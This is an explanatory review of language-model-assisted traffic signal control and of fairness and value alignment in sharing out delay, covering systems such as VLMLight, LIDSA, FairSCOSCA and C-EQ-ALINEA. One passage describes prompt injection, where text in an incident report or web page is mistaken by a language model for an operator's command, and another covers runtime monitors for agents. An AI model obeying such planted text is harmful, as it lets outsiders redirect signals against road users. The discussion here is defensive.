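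*VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two designs. An image-reading model describes each camera's view in words, and a language model uses the descriptions to decide whether the situation is routine. If it is, a policy trained by reinforcement learning picks the signal phase. If an ambulance is coming, three further language-model steps summarise the traffic for each phase, choose a phase, and check that it is currently allowed.

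The paper's simulations covered junctions in Songdo in South Korea, Yau Ma Tei in Hong Kong and Massy in France. In Songdo, emergency vehicles waited 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 22.0 under the best reinforcement learning method. In Yau Ma Tei, the wait fell from 5.2 seconds to 2.2. The paper says travel time for ordinary traffic rose by less than 1 per cent everywhere. That is true in Songdo, where it was 87.1 seconds against 86.8, but the paper's results for Yau Ma Tei show 39.8 seconds against 38.1, an increase of 4.5 per cent.

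These experiments used different junctions and baselines, so their figures do not show which design is better. The stronger argument for keeping a conventional controller is that it limits the effects of failures. If the language model stops responding, the signals can carry on with their last settings. A wrong value of *c* produces poor timings that can be very unfair to one street, but they stay within the controller's limits.

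### Vehicles that state their own intentions

An instruction can also come from the vehicles. Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (2026), in *LIDSA*, simulated a junction without traffic lights, where each connected vehicle declares its route, priority class, acceptable delay and the weight to give smooth driving. A language model assigns each approach one of three roles: go, yield, or share the junction with a conflicting approach at reduced speed. A conventional program converts the role into a recommended speed. For example, a car with right of way that is 100 metres from the junction, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and needing 2 seconds to cross, will be clear in 9.2 seconds. A yielding car, also 100 metres away, then slows to 39 kilometres an hour and arrives just as the junction clears.

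The software queries the model when a vehicle is 400 metres away but applies the roles only from 200 metres, which allows about 14 seconds for an answer. The model took less than 2 seconds on average. The software also reuses earlier answers for similar situations, which covered 98.8 per cent of requests in medium traffic.

In medium traffic, the average delay was 22 seconds, compared with 73 for the best alternative, which advised drivers on speed without a language model. Fixed signals caused 204 seconds of delay, which is surprisingly long for a junction at 63 per cent of capacity, so that baseline may have been weak. Near capacity, the advantage over speed advice almost vanished (262 seconds against 264).

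Lakas and colleagues assign safety to a conventional watchdog program rather than the language model. The watchdog divides the junction into tiles, and if two vehicles on conflicting paths occupy the same tile, it slows the later one to 2 metres a second. They write that this prevents collisions even when the model is wrong, but they report no collision figures. At the simulated car's braking rate, slowing from 50 kilometres an hour to 2 metres a second takes 21 metres, and the conflict zone is only 12 metres across. The watchdog will therefore be too late unless it acts well before a car reaches the zone. The system also relies heavily on the watchdog if the language model misses its deadline, because every approach then gets permission to go, although this never happened in the tests.

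### Where the translation can fail

Delay is the easiest failure to measure. VLMLight's full reasoning took 11.5 seconds in Songdo, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel 160 metres. Wang, Chen and colleagues consider this acceptable because a minimum green and amber together last 13 seconds. That leaves a margin of 1.5 seconds, and Li and colleagues note that nobody has measured how often the system would miss the deadline. The translation can be slow for an instruction that lasts all night, provided the software does not repeat it at every signal change.

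Wrong grounding is harder to notice because the output can look correct. Li and colleagues describe a road-warning system that nearly always produced messages in the right format but was poor at identifying which lanes were open. In a city with two hospitals, the duty manager's instruction could produce a correctly formatted rule for the wrong route. A second language model may not catch the error. Wei and colleagues' checker tests whether the new settings apply to the affected lanes, but it takes the list of those lanes from the language model's interpretation of the incident. A map of the junctions that the software proposes to change would give the manager a better chance of spotting the error.

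Another operator may already have promised a clear run out of the football stadium until 23:00. If the two routes cross, software that follows the latest message will cancel the first promise without telling anyone. The software must also check who is entitled to give instructions. Li and colleagues warn that an incident report or web page can contain text that a language model mistakes for an operator's command. They recommend giving the model as few permissions as possible and checking the details of every action it requests. In LIDSA, all conflicting traffic yields to a vehicle that declares itself an ambulance, and the design includes no step to verify the claim.

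An instruction can also become outdated after the manager gives it. In the *Virtual Traffic Police* algorithm, the adjusted settings stay in force until the next update. If the roadworks finish and nobody changes the incident report, the reopened lane keeps its value of 0, and the controller ignores the cars in it.

### Watching the instruction while it runs

Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, argue that AI in transport needs continuous monitoring while it is in service. They want it to cover robustness, fairness and privacy as well as technical measures, such as accuracy and whether an update has broken something that used to work. Versioned records of data and models would let engineers reproduce a failure.

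Li and colleagues make more specific proposals for agentic systems, in which a language model acts by calling other software. They would have each log entry link the input, the software the model called, the results of any checks and the action someone approved. Timing tests would report the slowest responses as well as the average. Before such a system controls anything, they would test it on recorded traffic, then in simulations of difficult conditions, then alongside the live system without control of the signals.

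Monitors can also check formal rules while a system runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check language-model agents, reports that existing monitors can check a temporal-logic rule in milliseconds, and that some estimate the probability of a violation and warn of it tens of seconds ahead. Thirty seconds' warning would be useful on the hospital route, where changing the green light can take 21 seconds. But a monitor checks the software's translation of the operator's instruction, including any mistakes in it.

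For the hospital route, a monitor could track how long each ambulance waits for a green light and how long everyone else has been waiting, provided the junctions have suitable detectors. Road sensors cannot show, however, that the hospital has started sending ambulances elsewhere. If that happens at 02:00, both rules can be met for the rest of the night while the priority helps nobody. The hospital therefore needs a way to tell the control room, and the manager on duty needs the authority to cancel a colleague's instruction.

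## Fairness in sharing out delay

Giving priority to a hospital route takes green time from the streets that cross it. A controller that simply minimises total delay can also make drivers on a quiet side street wait longer than those on a busier one, although nobody decided that their time matters less. Suppose that stopping a main road delays 20 drivers by 30 seconds each, or 600 seconds in all, and that one car a minute arrives on the side street. Letting each car through at once causes 600 seconds of main-road delay per side-street car. If the controller waits until four cars have gathered, that delay falls to 150 seconds per side-street car, and the four wait 90 seconds on average. The total of 240 seconds per side-street car is the lowest possible, but the first of the four waits three minutes. With six cars a minute on the side street, the lowest total comes from groups of 11, and the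 first car waits only 100 seconds.

Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) describe the same problem in learned controllers in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*. A reward based on queue length can minimise total waiting time, but it counts a car that has just arrived the same as one that has waited ten minutes, so a few vehicles may wait intolerably long. Such waits can also be dangerous because, as Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *FairSCOSCA*, drivers often see them as unfair and run the red light.

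### Two plans for one junction

Suppose a junction has 900 vehicles on the main road and 100 on the side road. Plan A delays each main-road vehicle by 15 seconds and each side-road vehicle by 120. Plan B delays them by 22 and 60 seconds. The mean delay is 25.5 seconds under Plan A and 25.8 under Plan B. A controller that minimises total delay therefore chooses Plan A, even though Plan B halves the longest delay and adds only 0.3 seconds to the mean.

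Several measures pick up what the mean misses. For *n* vehicles with delays *d*₁, *d*₂, … and mean *m*, the usual ones are:

- Maximum wait: the largest *d*ᵢ
- Variance: (1/*n*) Σ (*d*ᵢ − *m*)²
- Gini coefficient: Σᵢ Σⱼ |*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*)
- Jain's index: (Σ *d*ᵢ)² / (*n* Σ *d*ᵢ²)

The Gini coefficient is the average difference in delay between two randomly chosen vehicles, divided by twice the mean delay. It is zero when all delays are equal and approaches 1 when one vehicle bears nearly all the delay. Under Plan A, a random pair has one vehicle from each road 18 per cent of the time, and their delays then differ by 105 seconds, so the coefficient is 0.18 × 105 / 51, or 0.37. Jain's index, which comes from communication networks, rises as delays become more equal, from 1/*n* at worst to 1 when all delays are equal.

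| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 25.5 s | 25.8 s |
| Maximum wait | 120 s | 60 s |
| Variance | 992 s² | 130 s² |
| Gini coefficient | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Jain's index | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Sharing delay more evenly can add little to the average wait. In an early simulation of a junction with eight lanes, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared a standard learned controller with one that also tried to even out waits between lanes. The second controller made waits much more equal and raised the average by 1.5 per cent, from 420.72 to 427.05 time steps.

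So far each vehicle has counted once, however many people it carries. Suppose two of the side-road vehicles are buses with 50 people each, and every other vehicle carries one person. Total person-delay is then 37,260 seconds under Plan A and 31,680 under Plan B, so the ranking reverses even if only the total matters. Four people on each bus would be enough to reverse it. If the 50-person buses are on the main road instead, Plan A has the lower total by nearly 1,000 person-seconds.

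### One formula for several ideas of fairness

Alpha-fairness lets a planner choose how much extra weight to give the worst-off. The formula applies to something people want more of, so delay has to be turned into a benefit first. Say that each driver can spare three minutes at the junction, and let *u* be the part of the three minutes that the delay leaves over. The planner maximises

Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−*α*) / (1 − *α*), or Σ ln *u*ᵢ when *α* = 1

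With *α* = 0, the formula gives the total. With *α* = 1, it gives proportional fairness, which engineers often use to share out bandwidth and to time traffic signals, according to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020). As *α* grows towards infinity, only the worst-off count. This is max-min fairness, which *Controlling congestion on complex networks* (2015) describes as first giving the poorest users as much as possible, then the next poorest, and so on. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) adapts the formula into an objective for training several agents at once.

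Under Plan A, a side-road driver has 60 seconds left over and a main-road driver has 165. One more second for the side-road driver therefore counts (165/60)^*α* times as much as one for the main-road driver, which is 2.75 times when *α* is 1 and 7.6 times when it is 2. Plan A scores higher at *α* = 0, but Plan B scores higher at any value above about 0.08, so even a slight concern for the worst-off is enough to change the choice to Plan B.

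The three minutes are arbitrary, but the result depends on them. If each driver could spare an hour, the side-road driver would have 58 minutes left under Plan A and 59 under Plan B, and proportional fairness would go back to Plan A by a small margin. Proportional fairness also matches the Nash bargaining solution, a standard account of what rational people would agree to. This gives only limited support for setting *α* to 1, because a bargain depends on what each side would have without a deal and, according to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, the bargaining argument for fairness is weak in general.

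### Teaching a controller to dislike long waits

Raeis and Leon-Garcia built fairness into the reward. At each time step, their controller receives a penalty of 1 + *k*(2*d* − 1) for every waiting vehicle, where *d* is how long that vehicle has waited. A vehicle that waits three steps adds (1 + *k*) + (1 + 3*k*) + (1 + 5*k*) = 3 + 9*k* to the penalty, and one that waits *w* steps adds *w* + *kw*². Because of the squared term, one wait of 120 seconds adds more than two waits of 60. With delays in seconds, Plan B gets the better reward once *k* exceeds about 0.0004. They tested *k* = 2, at which the penalty depends almost entirely on the squared waits.

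The simulated junction had steady traffic on the main road and bursts of traffic on the side road. Compared with *k* = 0, the fair version reduced both the longest wait and the wait that 95 per cent of vehicles stayed below. It had the lowest maximum wait on the main road and did about as well as max-pressure on the side road. Hand-written rules let more main-road drivers through without stopping but left others with extreme waits.

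Their second controller applies fairness to streams of traffic rather than to individual vehicles. It is designed to keep the flows on the two roads in a fixed ratio whenever both have traffic. In the test, the ratio was 1.5 to 1. This protected the main road from surges on the side road, so a fairness rule can also benefit the larger flow.

*DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) penalises the longest current wait multiplied by the number of people or vehicles queueing. A pedestrian who has waited alone for 60 seconds scores 60, while ten cars whose longest wait is 10 seconds score 100, so the cars come first. If the cars' score doesn't change, the pedestrian's will equal it once they have waited 100 seconds. *DeCoR* then applies an exponential to the scores, which makes high scores count far more. With the crossings kept in the same places, adding the exponential cut the longest wait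 by 32 per cent for vehicles and 18 per cent for pedestrians, and total waiting also fell.

A limit on how many times in a row a controller can skip a phase is another way to stop it from neglecting a street. Satheesh and Powell intended their limit partly to give all lanes similar attention. The count of skips resets whenever a phase gets its turn, whether two cars or 20 were waiting, so equal attention can still produce very unequal delays.

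### FairSCOSCA, a change to existing signal systems

Most cities will not replace their signal systems with a learned controller soon, so a small change to an existing system may be more useful than a better algorithm. FairSCOSCA, from January 2026, proposes two changes to SCOOT and SCATS. Both systems are proprietary, so Riehl and colleagues built an imitation from published descriptions. The imitation gives more green time to the phase with the highest degree of saturation, which is the share of its green time that traffic uses.

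The first change takes waiting into account. The busiest phase gains green in proportion to

*a* × (difference in saturation) − (1 − *a*) × (*e*^*N* − 1)

where *N* is the largest total waiting time on any opposing approach and *a* sets the balance. The exponential grows so fast that *N* presumably has to be scaled down first, because at *a* = 0.5 a single second of waiting would outweigh any difference in saturation. In the published formula, the penalty can stop the busy phase from gaining green but cannot take away green it already has.

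The second change helps a driver who has just missed a green. If a vehicle arrives at a red light and would wait longer than a set threshold, the controller takes a few seconds from the current green and gives them to the waiting phase. The phase that lost the seconds gets them back in the next cycle. A junction can do this only once per cycle, and not in two consecutive cycles.

Riehl and colleagues simulated traffic from a weekday afternoon peak in March 2024 on Schorndorfer Strasse in Esslingen, Germany, which has five signalled junctions and 11 bus lines. They tuned the controllers for average delay alone. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

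| Controller | Vehicles served | Average delay | Longest delay | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of SCOOT/SCATS | 12,135 | 127 s | 878 s | 0.509 |
| With waiting times | 12,470 | 114 s | 852 s | 0.499 |
| With early switching | 12,191 | 129 s | 808 s | 0.496 |
| Max-pressure | 10,438 | 145 s | 1,247 s | 0.577 |
| Fixed timetable | 7,462 | 325 s | 2,677 s | 0.641 |

The first change improved every column, so it has appeal even for an engineer who doesn't care about fairness. The fairness gains are small, however. The longest delay was still about 14 minutes, and it fell by only 26 seconds, compared with a standard deviation between runs of around 300 seconds. The gap between the ordinary system and max-pressure is much larger. The standard method is fairer than it looks because, as Riehl and colleagues explain, a phase with plenty of green tends to use less of it, so its saturation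 falls and it stops gaining more.

It is less clear whether side roads gained relative to the main road. With waiting times included, median delay fell by 17 seconds for drivers who started on the main road and by 9 seconds for those from side roads, so the gap between the two groups widened from 22 to 31 seconds. In a separate breakdown in the same paper, the gap in average delay shrank from 6 seconds to 2, but average delay rose on both kinds of road, which is hard to reconcile with the overall fall from 127 to 114 seconds.

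### C-EQ-ALINEA, sharing the queue between ramps

Ramp meters raise the same question over a longer distance, because the cars that one ramp lets in use up space that drivers further along will need. ALINEA, a widely used method, controls each ramp separately. It measures occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is over a detector on the motorway, and adjusts the ramp's flow *q* at each cycle:

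*q*(new) = *q*(old) + *K* × (target occupancy − measured occupancy)

*C-EQ-ALINEA* (Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues, 2026) adds a term, *K*_c × (average flow of neighbouring ramps − this ramp's flow), with nearer ramps given more weight in the average. If a ramp lets in 12 cars a minute, its neighbours average 8 and *K*_c is 0.25, the term lowers the ramp's flow by one car a minute. The ramps need to exchange only their flows, so they don't need a central computer. But the term evens out flows rather than delays. A ramp with twice as many cars as its neighbours needs roughly twice their flow to give its drivers the same wait, and the term pushes its flow back towards their average.

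The simulation covered Amsterdam's A10 ring road, 32 kilometres long with 20 on-ramps, from 10:00 to 18:00. METALINE is an older method that coordinates the ramps centrally. The last three columns of the table are versions of C-EQ-ALINEA that use one or three neighbours on each side. The "local" version scales distances to the neighbourhood instead of the whole network.

| | No meters | ALINEA | METALINE | One neighbour | Three neighbours | One neighbour, local |
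|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that set off | 44,994 | 44,812 | 43,555 | 43,749 | 40,798 | 43,717 |
| Total delay (hours) | 3,591 | 2,230 | 2,079 | 1,936 | 1,479 | 2,601 |
| Average delay at the worst ramp | 550 s | 330 s | 325 s | 272 s | 259 s | 454 s |
| Gini across ramps | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.199 | 0.189 | 0.289 |

Riehl and colleagues recommend the version with three neighbours, which has the best delay and fairness figures. However, about 9 per cent fewer vehicles set off with this version than with no meters. If the missing vehicles were queuing beyond the edge of the simulated network, the delay figures would omit their waiting time. Compared with ALINEA, this version saved 751 hours of delay but let about 4,000 fewer vehicles set off, so an average wait of 11 minutes per missing vehicle would cancel the saving. The method also assumes that ramps have room for their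 queues.

The version with one neighbour is better evidence that the idea works. It handled slightly more vehicles than METALINE, with less delay, a better result at the worst ramp and a lower Gini coefficient.

### Fair turns for automated vehicles

Shi and colleagues' junction for automated vehicles, from November 2025, has no queue of cars behind a red light. To choose whose turn it is, the upper layer gives each vehicle a score *p*, based on how long it has waited and how recently it had a turn, and then adjusts the score for inequality:

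*p*ᵢ − 1.5 × (average amount by which others are ahead of *i*) − 0.5 × (average amount by which *i* is ahead of others)

Finally, the formula adds a bonus for vehicles whose speed is far from the average, and the vehicle with the highest result goes next. The adjustment for inequality comes from behavioural economics, in which people dislike inequality and mind it more when they are behind. With these weights, the adjustment never changes the order on its own. Three vehicles with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 end up with 0.675, 0.3 and −0.375, in the same order as before. It can affect the order only by changing how much the speed bonus counts. The waiting part of the score also stops growing after ten time steps, or about half a second, so a vehicle that has waited a minute gets no more credit than one that has waited a second.

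In simulated heavy traffic spread very unevenly between the approaches, the framework handled 3,480 vehicles an hour, compared with 2,400 for fixed signals, and cut average delay from 7.1 to 4.1 seconds. Delays also became more even, with the standard deviation falling from 3.2 to 1.6 seconds. Jain's index rose from 0.80 to 0.95, but Shi and colleagues calculate it from the number of turns each vehicle gets, not from delay. The gains came with smaller gaps between vehicles. None collided, but in some tests without signals two came within 14 centimetres of each other. These results do not carry over to a junction with human drivers or pedestrians, who cannot take turns every fraction of a second.

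### Who is detected and who is counted

Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 studies of learned control across several junctions and found only two whose reward included anyone outside a vehicle. Their own controller counts people. At each moment it pays a penalty of one for every pedestrian waiting and every occupant of a vehicle moving at less than 5 kilometres an hour. They tested it on a simulated corridor of three junctions in Elgin Street, Melbourne. These are the rush-hour results for four of the ten controllers:

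| Controller | Average delay per vehicle | Average wait per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 311 s | 304 s |
| CMRM, a learned rival | 238 s | 57 s |
| MASAC, a learned rival | 199 s | 70 s |
| Counting people | 134 s | 72 s |

Pedestrians did far better than under the timetable, which doesn't take them into account, but they still waited longer than under two of the rivals. Zhang and colleagues think this kind of result probably occurs because far more people are in vehicles than on foot. Even when a pedestrian counts as much as a driver, a small group can lose out to a large one, as the side road did under Plan A.

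Poudel and colleagues' *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a simulation of a campus street where pedestrians outnumbered vehicles by 11 to 1. Compared with fixed signals, their controller cut waiting by 79 per cent for pedestrians and 65 per cent for vehicles. Pedestrian waits fell from 5.9 seconds to 2.1, as short as at crossings without signals. The controller did this by switching the signals about five times as often, which suits a street with many walkers and few cars better than a busy main road.

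A controller can count road users only once it has detected them. Poudel and colleagues assume that sensors can detect a vehicle 100 metres from a junction but a pedestrian only within 5 metres of a crossing. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second gives the controller about four seconds' notice. A bus detected from 250 metres at 50 kilometres an hour gives it 18 seconds, so the controller can prepare for the bus but only react to the pedestrian.

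Cyclists get the least attention in this research. Zhang and colleagues include them among street users but simulate only cars, buses and pedestrians. Riehl and colleagues leave priority for cycling to future work on FairSCOSCA.

### Where bus and ambulance priority pushes the delay

Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, trained a controller with a dial for bus priority. Staff can set the weight on bus delay anywhere from 0 to 1 without retraining it. The reward also includes a penalty when the worst-delayed tenth of other vehicles have waited more than 120 seconds on average. At one simulated Chicago junction, the average delays were:

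| Controller | Buses | Other vehicles | Worst-delayed tenth of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 94 s | 92 s | 295 s |
| Timetable with rule-based bus priority | 59 s | 83 s | 253 s |
| Learned, bus weight 0.3 | 36 s | 57 s | 165 s |
| Learned, bus weight 0.5 | 31 s | 58 s | 174 s |
| Learned, bus weight 0.7 | 33 s | 65 s | 198 s |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 added 24 seconds to the delay of the worst-off drivers without making the buses any faster. At a New York junction, the same change saved buses almost 3 seconds and delayed other vehicles by about 1.4 seconds, which may be a good trade-off. A city that chose one weight for every junction would get both results. Adam and Schmidtner also left passenger numbers out of these tests, so the controller gives an empty bus returning to the depot the same priority as a full one.

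*Adaptive Transit Signal Priority based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles* (2024) reports that giving buses priority slightly shortens delays for other traffic on the main road and slightly lengthens them on the side street. The effect of one bus is small, but the paper cites evidence that at 95 per cent of capacity it lasts for up to about 300 seconds on the side street. If buses request priority every four minutes, each request can arrive before the side street has recovered from the last. FairSCOSCA's rule that a phase gets its lost seconds back in the next cycle would be one way to stop the delay from building up.

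Few people would call it unfair for an ambulance to go first, but giving it priority can delay other drivers more than necessary. In simulations reported in *EMVLight* (2021), traditional pre-emption, which forces signals to green for an emergency vehicle, raised average travel time by around 10 per cent. A common design starts pre-emption when the vehicle passes a fixed point. If the queue stretches back beyond that point, the green comes too late, and if the road is empty, cross traffic stops earlier than it has to.

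In *Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations*, Roy, Hunter and colleagues (2026) look for the latest moment at which pre-emption still gives the emergency vehicle its fastest trip. They searched for that moment at each junction in 160 simulations of a Georgia corridor in the evening peak, then trained models to predict it from ordinary detectors and the vehicle's position. The models can start pre-emption earlier than the usual point, about 300 metres away, but never later, so a bad prediction cannot leave the vehicle worse off than the traditional design. Roy and colleagues report near-optimal emergency trips with little effect on cross traffic. Reducing delay on the cross street is therefore fairer to its drivers and barely slows the emergency vehicle.

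### When the measures disagree

Plan B beats Plan A on every fairness measure in the first table, but a better fairness score doesn't always mean a better plan. A Plan C that delayed all 1,000 vehicles by 60 seconds would have perfect scores, with a variance and Gini coefficient of zero and a Jain's index of 1. Compared with Plan B, it would add 38 seconds for each main-road driver without reducing anyone's delay on the side road. Raeis and Leon-Garcia also warn that a high Jain's index can mean that everybody waits equally long at a junction that works badly.

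The Amsterdam results contain the opposite case. In the local version with one neighbour, average delay across the ramps fell from 283 to 211 seconds and the worst ramp improved by 96 seconds, yet the Gini coefficient got worse, because some ramps gained much more than others and two lost time. An authority that judged the meters by the Gini coefficient alone would have switched them off. (The paper's own summary gives the worst ramp as 283 seconds, but its list of ramps has one at 454.)

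*FairSCOSCA* deals with disagreement about fairness by reporting four measures, each paired with a philosophy: the Gini coefficient for egalitarianism, the longest delay for John Rawls, total travel time for utilitarianism and average delay for the economist John Harsanyi. This is better than relying on one number, but the four measures are not all independent, because total travel time and average delay always rank two plans in the same order for a fixed set of journeys.

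### From one junction to a whole trip

Fairness at each junction doesn't guarantee fairness across a city, and unfair delays at single junctions can add up to a fair total. Suppose every driver passes through ten junctions like the one in the example, nine times on the main road and once on the side road. Each driver waits 9 × 15 + 120 = 255 seconds under Plan A and 9 × 22 + 60 = 258 under Plan B, so Plan A treats everyone equally and saves each of them three seconds. But someone who comes from the side road at all ten junctions waits 20 minutes under Plan A and 10 under Plan B. A signal controller that only counts the cars at its own junction can't detect whether the long waits are shared among drivers or fall on the same people each time.

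The choice of unit also affects which controller looks fairest. C-EQ-ALINEA shared delay more evenly between ramps than METALINE, but METALINE was more even when Riehl and colleagues compared delay per kilometre for short and long trips. They also report a demand-weighted average, in which busy ramps count for more, and link it to Aristotle's idea that shares should be proportional to contributions.

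### Is equal delay what people are owed?

Even measuring everyone's delay perfectly would leave out much of what makes a wait unjust. Ninety seconds in the rain with a small child is worse than the same wait in a heated car. An ambulance has a claim to priority based on need, and a bus passenger might have one because the bus saves road space. Riehl and colleagues acknowledge in *FairSCOSCA* that people may also judge fairness by social background, means of transport or the purpose of a trip, none of which their measures include.

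Rawls's name is used particularly loosely here, because his principle concerns a society's basic institutions and the lifetime prospects of its worst-off members. The driver with the longest wait at a signal may be rich and in no hurry. Anyone taking the principle seriously would probably first ask which neighbourhoods have the long waits and whether people there have other ways to travel.

A limit on the longest wait is easier to defend than equal delay. People who disagree about whether to share delay by need, by contribution or equally can still agree that nobody should sit at a red light for 14 minutes, and a plan can help some people more than others and still meet the limit. The limit doesn't settle how to share delay below it, which is a political choice as much as a technical one.

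A limit on waiting time is also the only fairness rule here with a long record on real roads. Minnesota has capped its ramp waits since 2002. The results for FairSCOSCA, C-EQ-ALINEA and the learned controllers all come from simulations, which cannot show whether drivers find the waits fair. Riehl and colleagues suggest comparing FairSCOSCA with working SCOOT and SCATS installations and surveying drivers. They also want controlled field trials of the ramp method. Brisbane's planned pilot, where staff can rank types of road user, could provide some of this evidence if the council publishes the delays for each group.

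## Whose values count when they conflict

A controller in Brisbane could follow the staff's ranking of road users perfectly and still benefit some people by making others worse off. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) therefore divides AI alignment into two problems. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects.

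Direct and social alignment differ when a system has externalities, which are effects on people who didn't agree to them and aren't compensated. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the model is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed. When the car blocked the motorway ramp, direct alignment failed, because nobody wanted it to stop. Better engineering can fix that kind of failure, but it can't settle a disagreement about what the controller should do.

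### A bus controller that does as it is told

Adam and Schmidtner's bus-priority controller, which has a dial from 0 to 1, shows how an operator can meet its own goal while making others worse off. Suppose a city's bus department sets the dial and cares only about buses. At one simulated Boston junction, average bus delay was at most 72 seconds at all 11 settings tested, compared with 115 under a fixed timetable. Average delay for other vehicles ranged from 61 to 246 seconds, compared with 214 under the timetable. So at least one setting helped buses but made other vehicles wait about half a minute longer, on average, than under the timetable.

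A department that chose that setting would have a directly aligned controller. Whether the controller was also socially aligned would depend on things like how full the buses were, because Korinek and Balwit allow externalities as long as the balance is one that society would choose. The department could also have avoided the problem, since on average about nine of the 11 settings beat the timetable for both groups.

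The penalty for very long waits among other vehicles is in the general-traffic part of the reward, so raising the bus-priority setting weakens it. At 0.7 the penalty has 30 per cent of its full weight, and at 1 it has none. Adam and Schmidtner recommend keeping high settings for exceptions, monitoring the delay to other traffic, and lowering the setting if that delay passes a threshold.

### Fixed weights and the price of safety

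The simplest way to settle a conflict is to give each aim a fixed weight and add up the results. The weights are hardest to set when one of the aims is safety. Suppose a longer all-red period would delay 20,000 vehicles a day by 2 seconds each, or about 4,000 hours a year, and prevent one serious injury every five years. That is about 20,000 hours of delay for each injury prevented. A controller whose weights count an injury as equal to fewer hours than that will keep the shorter period.

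Few people could defend a particular number of hours per injury, and the injury estimate is just as uncertain. One recorded injury in five years is consistent with a true rate between one every two years and one every ten, so the time saved per injury could be anywhere from 8,000 to 40,000 hours. The people who save time are usually not the people who get hurt. A hard constraint on the all-red period still leaves the choice to whoever sets its length. Korinek and Balwit note that designers can also include moral duties in such a sum as penalties, but that the right weights are hard to determine.

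Giving every party equal weight still involves a judgment about whose values count, because someone has to decide which parties to include. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores a vehicle's path by the concerns of a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. It starts by giving each a third of the weight, then tries other weights. Adding a pedestrian to the equal split would cut everyone else's share to a quarter.

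Some compromises also can't be selected with any set of weights. For example, one signal plan might delay buses by 20 seconds and other vehicles by 80, a second might do the reverse, and a third might delay both by 55. With equal weights, the average delay is 50 seconds under each of the first two plans and 55 under the third. With any other weights, one of the first two plans does better still. A council might well prefer the third plan, but no weights would select it. Adam and Schmidtner acknowledge that their weighted sum may miss solutions of this kind.

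A written instruction can replace hand-set weights. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) had a language model compare pairs of short traffic records from one simulated junction and choose the one that better met an instruction. They then trained a controller on those choices. An instruction to balance the two directions gave almost equal flows. An instruction to prioritise north–south traffic because of buses raised that direction's share to 58 per cent, and one to keep north–south flow high because there might be emergency vehicles raised it to 77 per cent.

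The wording clearly affected the trade-off, but nobody had chosen 58 or 77 per cent. In a separate test on flow and carbon emissions, the method came close to a hand-tuned weighted sum, with emissions of about 65 grams a second compared with 60 for the sum. Tuning the sum had meant trying nine settings, whereas the language model's judgements cost 10 to 20 US cents per training run. The model made no choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons.

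### Letting drivers vote at the junction

In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) simulate a junction where two one-way roads cross and let the simulated drivers set the weights on the system's objectives while it runs. They trained one neural network to minimise stops, because cars emit most when they pull away from a standstill. It gave one road a permanent green light, which kept the number of stops low because each car on the other road stopped once and never moved again. A second network, trained to minimise waiting, switched the lights constantly and made cars stop often.

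The voting system keeps both networks and combines their scores every five seconds:

1. Each network gives a score *Q* to each action (keep the present green or switch), which estimates the future reward.
2. A softmax function turns each network's two scores into shares that add up to 1. The share for the first action is *q*₁ = *e*^*Q*₁ / (*e*^*Q*₁ + *e*^*Q*₂).
3. The system polls the vehicles on the incoming lanes, each of which prefers either fewer stops or shorter waits.
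4. The votes become weights. Under majority voting, the winning aim gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0. Under proportional voting, each aim's weight is its share of the vote.
5. The system multiplies each network's shares by its weight, adds them up for each action, and takes the action with the higher total.

Here is an invented case in which six drivers vote for fewer stops and four for shorter waits:

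| | Keep the green | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Shares from the stops network | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Shares from the waits network | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Total under majority voting | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Total under proportional voting | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Under proportional voting the four drivers get the outcome they prefer, because the choice affects waiting a lot and stops only a little. This is attractive, but it depends on the units. If the reward measured waiting in minutes instead of seconds, the gap between the waits network's scores would shrink sixtyfold. Its shares would be about 0.49 and 0.51, and the same ten votes would keep the light green, so an engineer's choice of unit can matter more than several votes.

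Korecki and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic 100 times at each of six levels, from 11 cars on one road and 6 on the other up to 32 on each. Drivers were split evenly between the two aims. Neither voting rule matched a single-aim network on its own aim, but both avoided the permanent red light and did fairly well on stops and waits. Proportional voting beat majority voting at four traffic levels and tied at one. In the heaviest traffic, it produced fewer stops but longer waits.

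They also trained networks on fixed combinations of the two aims. A weighted sum that gave each aim half the weight led to almost no stops but very long waits, so equal weights came close to leaving one aim out. A formula that multiplied the aims did better than voting in light traffic. In heavy traffic, each formula did badly on one measure, while proportional voting did well on both.

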